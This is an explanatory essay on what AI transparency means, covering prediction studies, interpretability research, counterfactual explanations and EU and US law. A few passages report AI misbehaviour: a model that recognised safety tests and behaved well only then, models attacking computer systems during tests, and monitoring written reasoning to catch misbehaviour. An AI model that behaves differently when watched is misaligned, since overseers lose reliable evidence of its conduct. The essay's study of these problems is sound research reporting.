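Training models to predict the effects of edits, without explaining anything, worked better. Two models trained this way did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model used for comparison. But when the researchers trained a different model on the same information about one of these models, it predicted just as well, so they found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported.

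Giving Opus 4.8 tools that read a model's internal activity did not help either. It predicted no better with any of the three tools than from the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first had caused the second. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary language, and its descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. This is evidence against using these tools to predict behaviour, but it is less informative about methods that alter a model's internal activity to see what happens. The researchers excluded those methods because they come close to running the experiment whose result the observer is supposed to predict.

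### Predicting a model by doing its job

An observer can also predict a model well without learning anything about it. For example, a doctor who diagnoses every patient correctly will also predict most of a good diagnostic model's outputs, because the model is usually right too.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, report evidence that language models take this shortcut when they act as observers. The observers had to predict the outputs of models that classify texts, for instance by deciding whether a film review is positive or which profession a biography describes. Even when an observer knew only the task and the possible answers, and saw no explanations or past outputs, it predicted more than 70% of the outputs correctly on several datasets.

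The researchers chose the test cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, as Hase and Bansal did in 2020, so an observer that always gave the right answer would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, the actual observer must have matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes, presumably because language models tend to find the same texts confusing.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of cases matters. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Three observers predict its outputs, first on 100 ordinary cases and then on 100 cases, half of which the model gets wrong.

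| Observer | Correct predictions, ordinary cases | Correct predictions, half of them errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 90 | 50 |
| Gives the right answer except where she shares the model's mistake, which is 40% of the time | 94 | 70 |
| Knows exactly what the model will do | 100 | 100 |

On ordinary cases, someone who knows nothing about the model scores almost as well as someone who knows everything about it.

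Explanations made little difference to the observers in these experiments. In one comparison, an observer predicted how a model would sort biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained the model's dentist category with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". The observer had the same average score with both methods. Explicitly telling observers to imitate the model generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance in short comments, where observers could not rely on knowing the right answer.

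Earlier researchers had tried to block the shortcut by replacing the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1". The observer then can't answer directly, because it doesn't know which label means "surgeon". But an explanation can score well just by revealing which label stands for which answer. Poché and colleagues showed this with a trivial explanation that only named the model's answer. It beat every genuine method they compared it with, although it revealed nothing about how the model decides.

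People can often predict a model's answers by doing the task themselves, which is a serious problem for defining transparency as predictability. Under that definition, a good diagnostic model is highly transparent to a doctor who has never heard of it, because her own diagnoses usually match the model's. But she fails to predict its mistakes, which are what a patient most needs to know about. The definition therefore needs to count only what an observer can predict beyond what she could have predicted by doing the task herself, and researchers need to check separately whether she can predict the model's mistakes.

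The simulatability gain partly achieves this, because it subtracts what the observer could predict without the explanation. But the shortcut can still distort the gain, making it too small if observers do the task themselves and ignore a good explanation, or too large if the explanation helps them do the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) reports an example from questions about short passages of text. Reading a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised an observer's accuracy in predicting that model by 24.0 percentage points, but it also raised accuracy in predicting other models by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore had little to do with Llama in particular.

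Poché and colleagues propose several remedies:

- include more cases that the model gets wrong;
- compare every explanation with a trivial one that gives away the answer;
- use several observers, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately;
- repeat the tests enough to get stable results, and report the size of any effect;
- choose new or difficult tasks that observers can't easily do themselves.

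These are sensible, but the first is not enough alone, since observers scored 70% even when half the cases were errors. Routinely testing whether an explanation predicts its own model better than it predicts others would also help. Poché and colleagues used fairly small language models as observers and did not let them reason before answering, so stronger observers might make better use of explanations. They also acknowledge that their results don't prove observers ignored the explanations.

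### Predicting misbehaviour from written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. An observer may be able to use that reasoning to predict one important property of a model's behaviour without predicting exactly what it will do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor, which may be a person or another model, can tell from the written reasoning that a model is taking dangerous actions.

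OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025 for how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. In the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that larger models or changes in training could weaken this advantage.

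Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful. In an example from *Would this change your answer?*, a model had to pick two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its written reasoning cited the programme's popularity. When the investigator moved the programme from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A monitor reading the reasoning would have got the cause wrong. But a model can favour the first item on a list without any reasoning, whereas it may be unable to carry out a complicated plan to do harm without writing its reasoning down. Monitorability concerns only actions that require written reasoning, so it gives no protection against harmful habits that don't.

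### Who can predict what

Running a model on a particular input is a more reliable way to find out what it will do than any explanation in these experiments. The claimant depends on explanations much more than the benefits office does, because only the office can rerun her file with one fact changed.

Strong language models are the best predictors so far among observers who can't run the model they are predicting. About 81% of the time, Opus 4.8 rated an edit that changed the behaviour of a small model, Qwen3-8B, as more likely to matter than one that did not. It used only the conversation, although the researchers had removed cases with no clear cause. In a separate test where Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, the figure was 87%.

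People can predict the output of a formula with two inputs if they can see the formula. There is little evidence that explanations help them predict anything more complicated, and for language models that evidence consists of an improvement of two percentage points among 28 volunteers. A larger study of people predicting current models would be more useful than another study of models predicting models, at least for judging whether explanations help the public.

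Developers can predict a fair share of their models' ordinary answers, but critics who complain about unforeseen behaviour mostly worry about rare and serious failures. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure describes average behaviour and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

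## Transparency as understanding how the system works inside

Tests of a model's outputs cover only the inputs that somebody tries, so people who want more assurance ask how the model works inside. By this definition, a system is transparent to a person to the degree that she understands how its internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers call this interpretability. The benefits office's points rule and network are good examples here because they differ only in how they work inside.

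### Working through the sums

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the strictest version of the definition. A model is transparent in this sense if a person can take an input and the model's weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton calls this simulatability, which is different from simulatability gain.

An adviser can work through the points rule in her head. If the office's network has 5,000 weights and each multiplication takes her five seconds, working out one claimant's score would take her about seven hours, which may or may not be reasonable. With a billion weights, it would take her about 158 years.

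Some models are easy to follow for one input but impossible to understand as a whole. A decision tree with a million endpoints may need only 20 yes-or-no questions to reach any of them. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of the test, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the work needed for a single output. Like Muehlhauser, he doubts that any type of model stays readable at every size.

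Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that following one input through to its output shows too little. The easiest path through a program, for example, might immediately print an error message. She doubts that following every path would be enough either, unless the person also knew how the parts of the program fit together. The office's network supports her view. It has only eight kinds of claimant to score, so an adviser could work through all of them in 56 hours. The adviser would then have eight scores, which the office could have printed in a second, but still wouldn't know what the units in the middle were doing.

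### Knowing what the parts mean

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The points rule meets this definition because its 3 is the penalty for a late report. The two-unit network that gives the same scores does not, although anyone could work through it in a minute. One of its units adds lateness to self-employment and the network then subtracts the total from the score, which no official would describe as a reason for suspecting anyone.

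Even weights that seem intuitive can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model's weight for vaccination may raise or lower the predicted risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes facts such as old age. Similarly, if the office added age to its rule and recalculated the points from past cases, the point for self-employment might disappear, so that point doesn't measure how suspicious self-employment is in itself.

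Algorithmic transparency, the last of Lipton's definitions, concerns the training procedure. For some simple statistical models, mathematicians can prove that training always reaches the same solution. Nobody can guarantee this for deep networks, so two training runs at the office could produce the same eight scores from different weights. Lipton notes that humans have none of these kinds of transparency, so it would be odd to require them for every decision.

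### Humphreys and Creel on opaque computation

In 2009 Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person who does not know all the elements relevant to explaining it. In 2004 he had described opaque computations as too fast for people to follow, and suggested that one would become transparent if somebody slowed it down enough to examine each step. Creel replies that the problem is a program's length, not its speed. People can read the logs after a program has finished, but checking every step of a long one could take more than a lifetime, and somebody who managed it might still not see how the steps work together.

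Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, the general rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including the effects of the hardware and the data. A person can have any of these without the others.

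Suppose a claimant moved house on 20 December and the office scores her on 10 January. An official who knows the points rule knows that a claimant loses 2 points for a move in the past year. If he doesn't know whether the code counts back twelve months or restarts each January, he lacks structural transparency. If a clerk entered the wrong date for her income report, the official couldn't find the error by reading the rule or the code. He would need to examine that particular run. Creel gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can corrupt the data even though nothing is wrong with the program.

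Neural networks often lack functional transparency. An engineer may know the training procedure and be able to trace how a small network responds to a picture, but still not know what general rule the network has learned.

### Checking a system before it runs

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposes a definition for developers. He calls a trained network mechanistically transparent if a tool could turn it into something like pseudocode, a plain description of its algorithm that developers could read without running the network. The description may contain large steps such as "detect cats", as long as further descriptions break those steps down.

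Filan expects ordinary testing to miss some of the situations that matter most. Developers can't simulate everything the head of a large company might face, and a powerful AI system could itself change the situations it meets. Some facts can't appear in training at all, and his example is the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody had factored when he wrote in 2020. A system could in principle behave well until it saw those factors and badly afterwards, and no test could include them.

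If the first failure might be catastrophic, developers have to detect the danger before they deploy the system. Filan concludes that they need structural definitions of dangerous properties, which refer only to facts that developers can establish before the system runs. He rejects definitions that depend on an observer's beliefs or on what the system does when it runs. For example, he rejects on both grounds a proposal that defines an agent as a system whose behaviour people can usefully predict only by assuming that it pursues a goal. Predictability on unseen inputs would also fail his test, because nobody can measure it without the system's outputs.

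Filan's argument is more convincing as an account of what safety requires than as a plan for achieving it. He acknowledges that nobody has a satisfactory definition of "belief" or "optimisation" that would let an inspector find one inside a network. People rarely understand even the machines they design at this depth. Probably nobody can explain how a laptop loads a web page all the way down to its logic gates. Most methods of studying networks involve running them on examples, but developers can do this in isolation, which keeps much of the benefit Filan wants.

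Applied to the benefits office, the definitions give these results:

| What a person must know | Points rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Every calculation, done by hand (hand simulation) | Takes seconds per claimant | Takes about seven hours per claimant |
| What each input, weight and calculation means (decomposability) | She knows all of them | She knows only the inputs |
| Whether training would give the same result again (algorithmic transparency) | Does not apply, because officials wrote the rule | Nobody can guarantee it |
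| Everything relevant to explaining a score (no epistemic opacity) | Three numbers and a cut-off | Unclear, even with every weight printed out |
| The general rule (functional transparency) | The model is the rule | She has eight results but not the rule behind them |
| How the code carries out the rule (structural transparency) | A short program shows it | She can follow each sum but not what it contributes |
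| What happened in one claimant's case (run transparency) | Depends on the office's records | Depends on the same records |
| An algorithm that developers can read before use (mechanistic transparency) | They can read it already | Somebody has to extract it first |

### Models simple enough to read

An organisation can avoid most of these difficulties by using a readable model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in her 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argues that a simplified explanation of an unreadable model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation and discard the model.

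Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. One of her examples is an alternative to COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. Loomis and the State disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, but anyone can see how this rule uses it and argue about whether it should.

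Critics reply that such examples come from tables of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests, whereas a single pixel in an image means nothing, and sound poses a similar problem. In *Beyond Sparsity* (2018), Wu, Hughes and colleagues compared models on tasks that included recognising a class of speech sounds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a neural network scored about 0.95 and a decision tree about 0.75. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of earlier ones. These narrow the performance gap for some tasks, but nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

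So Rudin's argument is strong for the decisions that critics complain about most. Benefits offices, courts and lenders mostly work from tables of facts, and an office whose network gives the same results as a points rule has no good reason to prefer the network. But a readable model doesn't make its readers vigilant. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, people who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting an obvious mistake it made.

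Developers can also try to build networks that are easier to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training language models with few connections between their units. For simple behaviours, these models contained small circuits that researchers could understand and that were sufficient to produce the behaviour. OpenAI calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and expects that extending it to its most powerful models will take much more work.

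### Testing a claim about a network's insides

For an ordinary network, researchers have to propose an account of what its parts do and then try to prove it wrong. Suppose an engineer wants to know how the two-unit version of the office's network treats late reports. That network computes h₁ = 2L + M + S and h₂ = L + S, and its output is 2h₁ − h₂.

1. She looks for a candidate. Among claimants who are not self-employed, h₂ is 1 for everyone who reported late and 0 for everyone who reported on time.
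2. She proposes that h₂ detects lateness and raises the score.
3. She alters it. She takes a claimant who reported late and moved, whose score is 5, and sets h₂ to 0.
4. She checks her prediction. If she were right, the score would fall, but it rises to 6.
5. She revises her account until its predictions succeed, and then measures how much of the network's behaviour it still leaves unexplained.

Unit h₂ did respond to late reports, and a chart of its activity would have looked convincing, but altering the unit showed that it lowers the score. Testing it on self-employed claimants would have exposed another mistake, because it responds to them as well. Researchers should also alter an unrelated part of the network by the same amount for comparison, because damage of any kind can change an output.

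The measurement in the last step can look good even when the engineer's account gets some decisions wrong. Suppose she settles on a simple account that gives 3 points for lateness, 2 for moving and half a point to everyone. The eight scores have an average squared distance of 3.5 from their mean. Her account misses every score by half a point, an average squared error of 0.25, so it leaves 0.25/3.5 of the variation unexplained, or about 7%. But it gives 3.5 to claimants who reported late and are self-employed but haven't moved. They actually score 4, so the office investigates them, and her account misses one of the three kinds of investigation.

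Researchers do something similar with language models, replacing part of a model's internal activity with what it should be according to their account and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word. The usual measure is loss, which is lower for better predictions. In 2024 many researchers relied on sparse autoencoders, additional models that try to rewrite a network's activity as a short list of recognisable features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best of these at a single layer usually made a model about as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside the field had not realised this, partly because papers reported the change in loss on a scale that made it look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to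 5.0, because improvements take more computing power as a model gets better.

### Why a model gave wrong answers

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, went through most of these steps with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by Anthropic. They prepared 129 two-choice questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, Haiku answered only 62 correctly (48.1%).

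The researchers looked for the cause in the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws information from earlier parts of a text. They found that features which respond to harmful intent combined with a feature connected to refusal, and together reduced the attention the model paid to the correct answer. If this explanation was right, turning down the refusal feature should restore the correct answers. Doing so raised accuracy to 93%, or about 120 questions, which recovered 58 of the 67 lost answers but left nine unaccounted for.

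This is good evidence that the refusal feature matters, but weaker evidence for the rest of the account, because turning down refusal might restore the answers even if refusal worked by some route other than attention. The claim about attention depends on the researchers' separate analysis of that mechanism. The 48.1% is also about what guessing would produce. Haiku could get that score because it can no longer find the right answer, or because it deliberately answers about half the questions wrongly. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

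### How much of a large model anyone understands

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow case, and researchers disagree about how far such methods will extend. One long-standing obstacle is that single neurons, the units of a network, seem to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If that is true, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

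In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread this evidence. He works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of models, and helped find some of the original examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape shared by cats and cars. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2% to 4%. A project he started in 2023 had found only 1.7% of an older model's neurons interpretable. He presents his conclusion as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

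The following month, his colleagues published a more systematic test, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of what each one did. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

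They also switched neurons off and replaced the missing activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage they estimated could be repaired this way. The remaining 27% measures what the descriptions miss, and the 73% applies only where neurons fire strongly.

These results are impressive, though the comparison with random text is the least demanding of them. A description such as "fires on mentions of Colorado" easily distinguishes a passage about Denver from a random one, but might not distinguish the Denver passage from one about Utah. The 2.9% is also an average. If a rare and dangerous behaviour depended on weak activations, switching them off could remove that behaviour without visibly changing the loss.

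Other researchers are more skeptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

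Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, although they seem to contradict each other. Describing single neurons is much easier than explaining how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Similarly, a person could know the job of nearly every employee in a large company without knowing why the company rejected a particular application. Cammarata says that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

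Anthropic's interpretability team has done the most to pursue complete explanations, but its priorities have changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made better progress. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

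Lindsey also argues that understanding models' internals is urgent. Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but this may stop working as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems during tests, and investigators need to find out why.

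Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes it as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical safety problems directly. One difficulty was the effort that detailed explanations required. In 2025, Anthropic presented a method for tracing the steps behind a model's answers. It said that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

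AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the difficulty may be permanent. A model can take up a terabyte, and there may be no account of it that is both faithful and short enough for a person to grasp. The argument is persuasive against complete explanations but applies less well to narrower questions, such as whether a refusal feature caused a wrong answer, which need only a small part of the full account.

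### What the inside can add to past behaviour

A system's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. If the benefits office starts recording how many times each claimant has moved, it can't tell from past decisions how the network will treat those numbers, but an inspector who can read the network's weights can work it out. The points rule gives 2 points to any claimant who has moved, however many times.

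In the two-unit network, a claimant who has moved twice, reported on time and is not self-employed has h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so her score is 4. The office would investigate her for moving house. Now imagine another network with one extra unit,

h₃ = M − 1, or 0 if that is negative

and an output of 2h₁ − h₂ − 2h₃. The extra unit is 0 for every claimant the office has ever scored, so both networks have identical records. But for the claimant who moved twice it is 1, which brings her score down to 2, as the points rule intends. Nobody could choose between these networks by studying past scores, while anyone who could read their weights would know which to use before the office changed its forms.

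However, an inspector has to include the silent unit, h₃, in her account. If she described units only by what they did on past files, she might leave it out because it did nothing on them. An account can therefore explain all of a network's familiar behaviour perfectly and still fail in a new setting.

Researchers have already used knowledge of a model's internals to correct a misleading test result. Nanda and colleagues recount that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions), the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

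The finding mainly showed that the original 0% was weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and someone who saw only that result would have been badly misled. The 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use either. Subtracting the pattern only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because interfering with a model's activity can cause behaviour that would not otherwise occur.

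Tools that only read internal activity did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits. Altering a model has worked better, because it shows what a feature does and not only that it is present.

### Specialists and claimants

Most of these definitions concern what experts can know. Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and considers only the opacity that knowledgeable people face. Filan wants developers to understand a system first and leaves other people for later. Putting developers first makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, since they can fix or withhold a dangerous model on everyone's behalf.

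Understanding how the system works inside helps a claimant much less. Suppose the office's engineer finds that 40 units of the network together represent late reporting, and proves it by altering them. But a claimant who wants to appeal needs to know that the office recorded her as late and that this raised her score. A caseworker can find that out by rerunning the claimant's file. If the claimant relies on the engineer's report, she also has to trust the engineer, who works for the office.

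Non-specialists can still use specialist knowledge of a model if somebody translates it for them. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) says that current methods rarely connect understanding to action. It proposes tools that would let experts in a field question a model, get explanations in the terms of that field and order specific corrections. A benefits lawyer could then find a fault without learning how networks work. This is a research agenda, and the explanations would have to be accurate, because the lawyer could not check them against the model's weights.

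### Which complaints an inside view answers

Understanding how a system works inside best answers the complaint about unforeseen behaviour, because it can reveal mechanisms that have not yet affected any output, such as the extra unit in the office's network. For large models, it still answers the complaint only partly, because researchers can explain particular behaviours but can't show that they have found every dangerous one.

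This kind of transparency also partly answers the complaint that errors can't be checked, for people with access to the model. Anyone reading the Dutch tax administration's risk model could have seen that nationality was one of its indicators. But an inspector who finds that a model uses postcodes still needs data on its results to learn whether it wrongly flags immigrants more often.

Whether this kind of transparency gives people the reasons they were missing depends on the model. If the office publishes a short points rule, claimants can use it to work out what counted against them. An engineer's account of a neural network gives them nothing to contest until someone turns it into a statement about their own case.

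Understanding how a system works doesn't resolve complaints about secrecy and undisclosed use, since an office can understand its system perfectly and tell nobody about it. It also doesn't make anyone answer for harm, though investigators who can trace a failure to a particular mechanism may find it easier to show who should have prevented it.

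## Transparency as giving reasons to the person affected

On this definition, a system is transparent to a person affected by one of its decisions to the degree that somebody gives her true reasons for that decision, in a form she can understand and use. For example, a claimant who gets a letter about a fraud investigation wants to know why the office picked her. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, separates explaining one decision from explaining how a system works in general. People can have either explanation without the other. An official who has never seen the office's full rule may still know that a late report made the difference in this claimant's case.

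### Causes and justifications

A person who asks "Why are you investigating me?" may want to know the cause of the investigation or the justification for it. The cause is that the office recorded a late report and a recent move, which add up to 5 points, and the cut-off is 4. A justification would show that the office is right to investigate people on these grounds, for instance because late reporters commit fraud more often.

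Suppose an office investigates a woman because a clerk typed the wrong date. The typo caused the investigation but doesn't justify it. If investigators later find a hidden bank account, it may justify investigating her, but it can't have been the cause, because nobody knew about it when the investigation began. If the office cites the account when she complains, it gives a good reason for investigating her, but not one it acted on.

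Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, suggest that a person in her position may ask whether the system is treating her fairly, or what she could do differently next time. She needs a justification to answer the first question and a cause to answer the second. A refused applicant is mainly asking for a justification, because she wants to know whether to accept the decision. But she needs to know the cause first, because evidence that people who report late often commit fraud is irrelevant to someone who reported on time.

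Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on philosophy and the social sciences to add that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect a few relevant causes rather than a complete list, and a chance to ask a further question. So a good answer to the claimant would tell her what would have had to be different for the office to take no action against her.

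### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people which facts led to a model's score and how those facts would have had to differ for the score to change. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if her income had been £45,000. Wachter and colleagues want these counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

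Producing such an explanation doesn't require understanding the model. A caseworker can change a fact in the claimant's file, run the model on it again and see the result. The claimant in our example reported late and moved recently but is not self-employed.

| What the caseworker changes | Score | Investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | Yes |
| She reported on time | 2 | No |
| She did not move | 3 | No |
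| She reported on time and did not move | 0 | No |

The office can truthfully write that it would not have investigated her if she had reported on time, or that it would not have done so if she hadn't moved. It has to decide which of these to tell her.

Suppose she did report on time and the office lost her form. If the letter mentions only the move, she will see that the office recorded it correctly and conclude that she has no grounds for complaint. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

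The two statements also differ as advice. A claimant who always reports on time can score at most 3, so she is safe whatever else changes. If she only stays at the same address, she could still score 4 by becoming self-employed and reporting late again. Either statement may stop being good advice once the office retrains its network.

Wachter and colleagues' answer to the problem of choice is to look for the smallest change that gives the desired result. Their method searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

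λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real record, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the desired score, and d measures how far apart the two records are. The search raises λ until the score is close enough to the desired one.

The choice now depends on how d is defined, because somebody has to decide what counts as a small change. If the office counts how many facts differ, the late report and the move tie at one each. Wachter and colleagues sometimes divide each change by the standard deviation of that fact, so a change counts as smaller when the fact varies more between people. Suppose 10% of claimants report late and 30% have moved. The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.46, so reporting on time is a change of 3.3 and not moving is a change of 2.2. The office would then tell her about the move, although the late report affected her score more and is the only one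 she could sensibly avoid in future.

Their experiments show the same effect. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, an entrance exam score and earlier grades, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One student, predicted to be slightly below average, had an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3. With an ordinary measure of distance, the answer was an exam score of 31.2 and a grade average of 4.4, which is above the top of the usual American scale. After they adjusted for how much each input varies, the answer was an exam score of 33.0, with the grade average unchanged at 3.3. Before they restricted race to its two real values, the search also changed the student's race from 0 to −0.65.

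That last result shows that a counterfactual can describe something impossible. This is a bigger problem for images, where a change too small for people to see can make a network give a completely different label. Telling a patient that the network would have labeled her scan healthy if a few hundred pixels had been slightly darker would be true but useless. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals are not yet reliable as explanations for such data. Counterfactuals suit decisions based on a short table of meaningful facts, which benefits offices and lenders mostly use.

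### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If a law authorises the decision, as one presumably would for a benefits office, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

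In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that none of this amounted to a binding right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in a recital, an introductory passage without legal force of its own. The EU's Court of Justice took a different view in February 2025, in the case of the customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract. This was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

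The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that assessed her, must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A benefits office would therefore fail to meet this standard if it sent a claimant its network's weights, but would probably meet it with a letter listing her three facts and their points.

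These rights apply only to decisions made by a machine alone. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court held that a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But an office may still fall outside Article 22 if its caseworkers genuinely reconsider each score before they open an investigation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system in an area the Act lists, such as employment, education or access to essential services, even if a human made the final decision. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The article applies only where other EU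 law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mainly adds to the GDPR where people make decisions with a machine's help.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may be of little use for some time. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those for classifying a system as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the areas that Article 86 covers. Article 86 was not postponed, but until that date an organisation could argue that no system yet qualifies as high-risk. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were already in use before the new date only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office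 that installed its network in 2025 and has not changed it since could try to refuse explanations under Article 86 until then.

The office's points rule may fall outside the Act, because one of the Act's recitals excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. A claimant could then have a right under Article 86 only if the network scored her, even though the points rule would give her the same score. The GDPR contains no such distinction.

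American credit law is older and in some ways more practical. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an "adverse action notice" that gives its specific principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. A typical reason is that her card balances are too high compared with her credit limits. Lenders generally give no more than four reasons.

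But the regulation's official commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice may cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant hasn't lived at her address long enough. If the benefits office wrote to our claimant this way, she would learn that her address mattered but not that a move eleven months ago would have counted and one thirteen months ago would not.

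France requires more of its public bodies. If a person asks, they must tell her which data an algorithm used and, where appropriate, how much weight each factor had in her case, even if the algorithm only advised an official. Our claimant could then learn that her late report counted for 3 points and her move for 2.

These provisions mostly concern causes. None requires the office to show that a late report deserves 3 points, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, sometimes require an organisation to justify its criteria.

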